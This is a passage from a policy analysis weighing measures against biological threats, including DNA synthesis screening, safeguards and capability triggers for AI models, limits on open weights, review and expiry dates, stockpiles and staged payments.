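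Most of the dispute is about who should write the rules. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the dangers, meaning that established companies could shape the rules to shut out rivals. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that uniform standards would make capture less likely. The market has many competing sellers, cheap tools are available, and regulators can adapt the rules to different kinds of business.

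The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a letter supporting compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This broad support makes a law more likely but is weak evidence that the law would be cheap. AI companies would bear almost none of the cost, and DNA companies that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to do the same.

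**Safeguards on AI models** can change faster than any other measure in the table. Amodei's estimate of what biological filters add to running costs leaves out the work that biologists lose. The benefit of safeguards is even harder to measure. Anterola and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model open to the public through its developer, lower if the developer checks its users, and possibly higher if the weights are public. This is a sensible way to compare forms of access, but they assume their values for cyberattacks and give none for biology. A company therefore cannot yet say how much an identity check reduces the danger.

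**Limits on open weights** apply where the exposure factor is highest. A narrow limit on models that have shown dangerous capability in a serious biological test is much easier to defend than a general ban, which would also deprive researchers of harmless models.

**Pre-release licensing** would let a government check a model before anyone could misuse it. It would also delay access for everyone, including the great majority of users who never ask about biology. Licensing would give officials power over a valuable product, and the secret testing rules of 2026 are a reason to worry about how they would use that power. The strongest argument for licensing is that the same examination could find dangers outside biology, such as help with cyberattacks.

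Disease surveillance is useful every year if it finds sick people or tests patients' samples for many diseases, but much less useful if it looks only for a weapon. Natural microbes often set off BioWatch, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that these false alarms undermined trust in it. The government should pay for a national network of new detectors only after they have worked in a few cities.

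Protective equipment is cheap by comparison. A stock of 400 million respirators that lasted five years would cost about $80 million a year, excluding storage, which is roughly what BioWatch cost in its cheaper years. Respirators work against many airborne diseases, and people can use them before anyone has identified the organism.

**Cleaner indoor air**, from better ventilation, filters or germicidal ultraviolet light, has the same advantage and could also reduce ordinary winter infections. The cost of a national programme is much harder to estimate because it depends on millions of different buildings. Owners would pay, but the people inside would get most of the benefit, so few owners will act without a subsidy or a rule. Hospitals and care homes are a reasonable place to start because infections do the most harm there.

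The case for expanding agent-specific stockpiles is the weakest, because restocking is expensive and an attacker can choose a different agent. Keeping some smallpox vaccine is still reasonable, because the disease is contagious and the vaccine also works against mpox. Before funding a new product for one unlikely agent, policymakers should compare it with spending the same money on masks and laboratory staff.

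### Rules that allow for mistakes

A government should publish the reasons for its policy, including the range of risk it assumes and the evidence that would change its mind. The officials behind the smallpox campaign did not do this. It should also publish cost estimates. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU funding and compulsory rules over ten years. People need this kind of comparison before a decision is made.

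Openness can conflict with security. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a plan from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), aims to keep attackers from telling which sellers might let a dangerous order through. Officials can still publish overall results without naming the sellers that failed a test. The plan also aims for more than 80% of companies to screen orders, and for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if both goals were met, an attacker who could identify the weak sellers would have a large advantage, because only about 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order if the second figure applies to the companies that screen.

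**Triggers tied to measured capability** would tighten a rule when AI becomes more dangerous and relax it when the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. AI companies already have capability thresholds, but these are vague. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in April 2026 that it is "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes" its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having passed a similar threshold without definitive evidence that it had. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, and specialists have not agreed on how to measure a model's help with the later, practical stages of an attack.

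Whether a trigger goes off can depend on the test it uses. In 2025, a trigger based on the virology troubleshooting test would have gone off in April, while one based on novices' success in the laboratory would not have gone off. Laboratory trials are closer to the real danger, but a trial needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 15%. Hong and colleagues had about half that many, so their chance of detecting such a rise was little better than even.

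Tying a major restriction to one result would therefore be unwise. A quick computer test could prompt a review and a larger trial, and policymakers could use the trial's results to decide whether to change the restriction. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standing capability to measure uplift rapidly, which would shorten the wait for those results.

**Review dates** catch changes that nobody thought to define as triggers. The clearest evidence for them comes from a water agency in Southern California, whose 25-year plan missed its cost goal in nearly 120 of 200 simulated futures, according to Lempert and colleagues. Checking supply and demand every five years, and correcting the plan when the gap grew too large, reduced the failures to about 30 without changing any of the first steps. These results come from a model and assume that the agency would act on what it found.

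The new US screening policy calls for a review at least every four years. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering all suppliers, with rules reviewed every two years. Two years is better, but AI models can change a lot in that time, so the rules also need capability triggers. An expiry date goes further than a review because the rule ends unless someone renews it. Expiry dates suit measures that expose people to harm or block legitimate work. One would have forced officials to justify continuing the smallpox campaign after inspectors found no smallpox in Iraq.

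**Staged payments** limit the loss when a purchase fails. Suppose a drug costs $100 million to develop and has a one-in-six chance of success. If the government pays half at the start and the rest only if the drug works, it will spend about $58 million on average. Congress adopted milestone payments after VaxGen's anthrax vaccine failed. Staged payments work poorly for laboratories and health departments, which lose trained staff when funding stops and starts.

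People who bear the risk of a precaution should receive compensation from the day it begins, not months later as in the smallpox vaccination campaign. Cash is less practical for AI restrictions because nobody can prove what a delayed experiment would have found. A free exemption process with a deadline for each decision would help biologists more, and public money could pay for small DNA sellers to review flagged orders. Some of that money would sometimes go to checks that companies would have made anyway, but this waste is tolerable if it keeps small sellers in business.

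Penalties can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Under the new screening policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which may lose federal funding for up to five years. Universities may respond by delaying everyone's orders more than the policy requires.

This is one reason to **measure side effects independently**. Monitoring in 2003 revealed the smallpox vaccine's risk to the heart. Under the new policy, NIST is to test whether screening catches dangerous orders, but only if funding is available. Someone also needs to measure how long legitimate orders take and how many scientists give up. IFP's plan sets percentages for coverage and effectiveness, but its only goal for access is that buying DNA remain "low-cost and low-friction". A measurable limit on delays would make that goal harder to ignore. AI companies should likewise let an outside body count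 the legitimate requests they block, with protection for users' privacy, because the companies' own figures cover only what they choose to publish.

### Where these rules can fail

**Triggers can come too late.** Newer models were already available when Hong and colleagues published their trial. A model could pass from harmless to dangerous between two tests. Companies can allow for this by acting when a model comes close to a threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but this will restrict some safe models.

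Officials may also promise to act later as an excuse for not acting now. The 2003 RAND book warns that decision-makers can "feign adaptivity to delay hard choices". A trigger is more credible if the rule sets out in advance what must be done, who must do it and by when, so that everyone can see if it isn't done.

**Expiry can end a rule that is still needed.** The gap in American DNA screening policy opened when the old rule lost force before a new one was ready. Hopkins lists deadlock in Congress among the obstacles to screening legislation, and the same deadlock could prevent a renewal. Companies are also less willing to hire staff or buy equipment for a rule that may soon expire. Cheap measures that burden few people, such as screening, should therefore stay in force unless repealed, with regular reviews. Automatic expiry makes more sense for broad limits on what scientists may ask an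 AI model.

**Cheap multi-purpose measures may be too weak if the threat is large.** In the high case of the worked example, screening and preparedness together still leave almost $13 billion a year of expected harm. Junaid Nabi's objection that an engineered pathogen could evade ordinary defences is strongest in this case. Masks and clean air would still help against many airborne engineered pathogens, but existing tests, drugs and vaccines might not.

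Governments can prepare stronger measures without applying them yet. They can draft licensing laws, train examiners and agree with companies on tests for much less than it would cost to restrict every new model. But officials can misuse powers held in reserve, so a law that creates them should specify the evidence needed to use them and let a court review the decision.

Preparation is not enough for open weights, because a developer may have published the model before a worrying trial leads a government to impose licensing. Someone has to decide in advance whether each release should go ahead, using the evidence available at the time. A developer with a strong model and poor test results in biology should wait for better results before releasing it.
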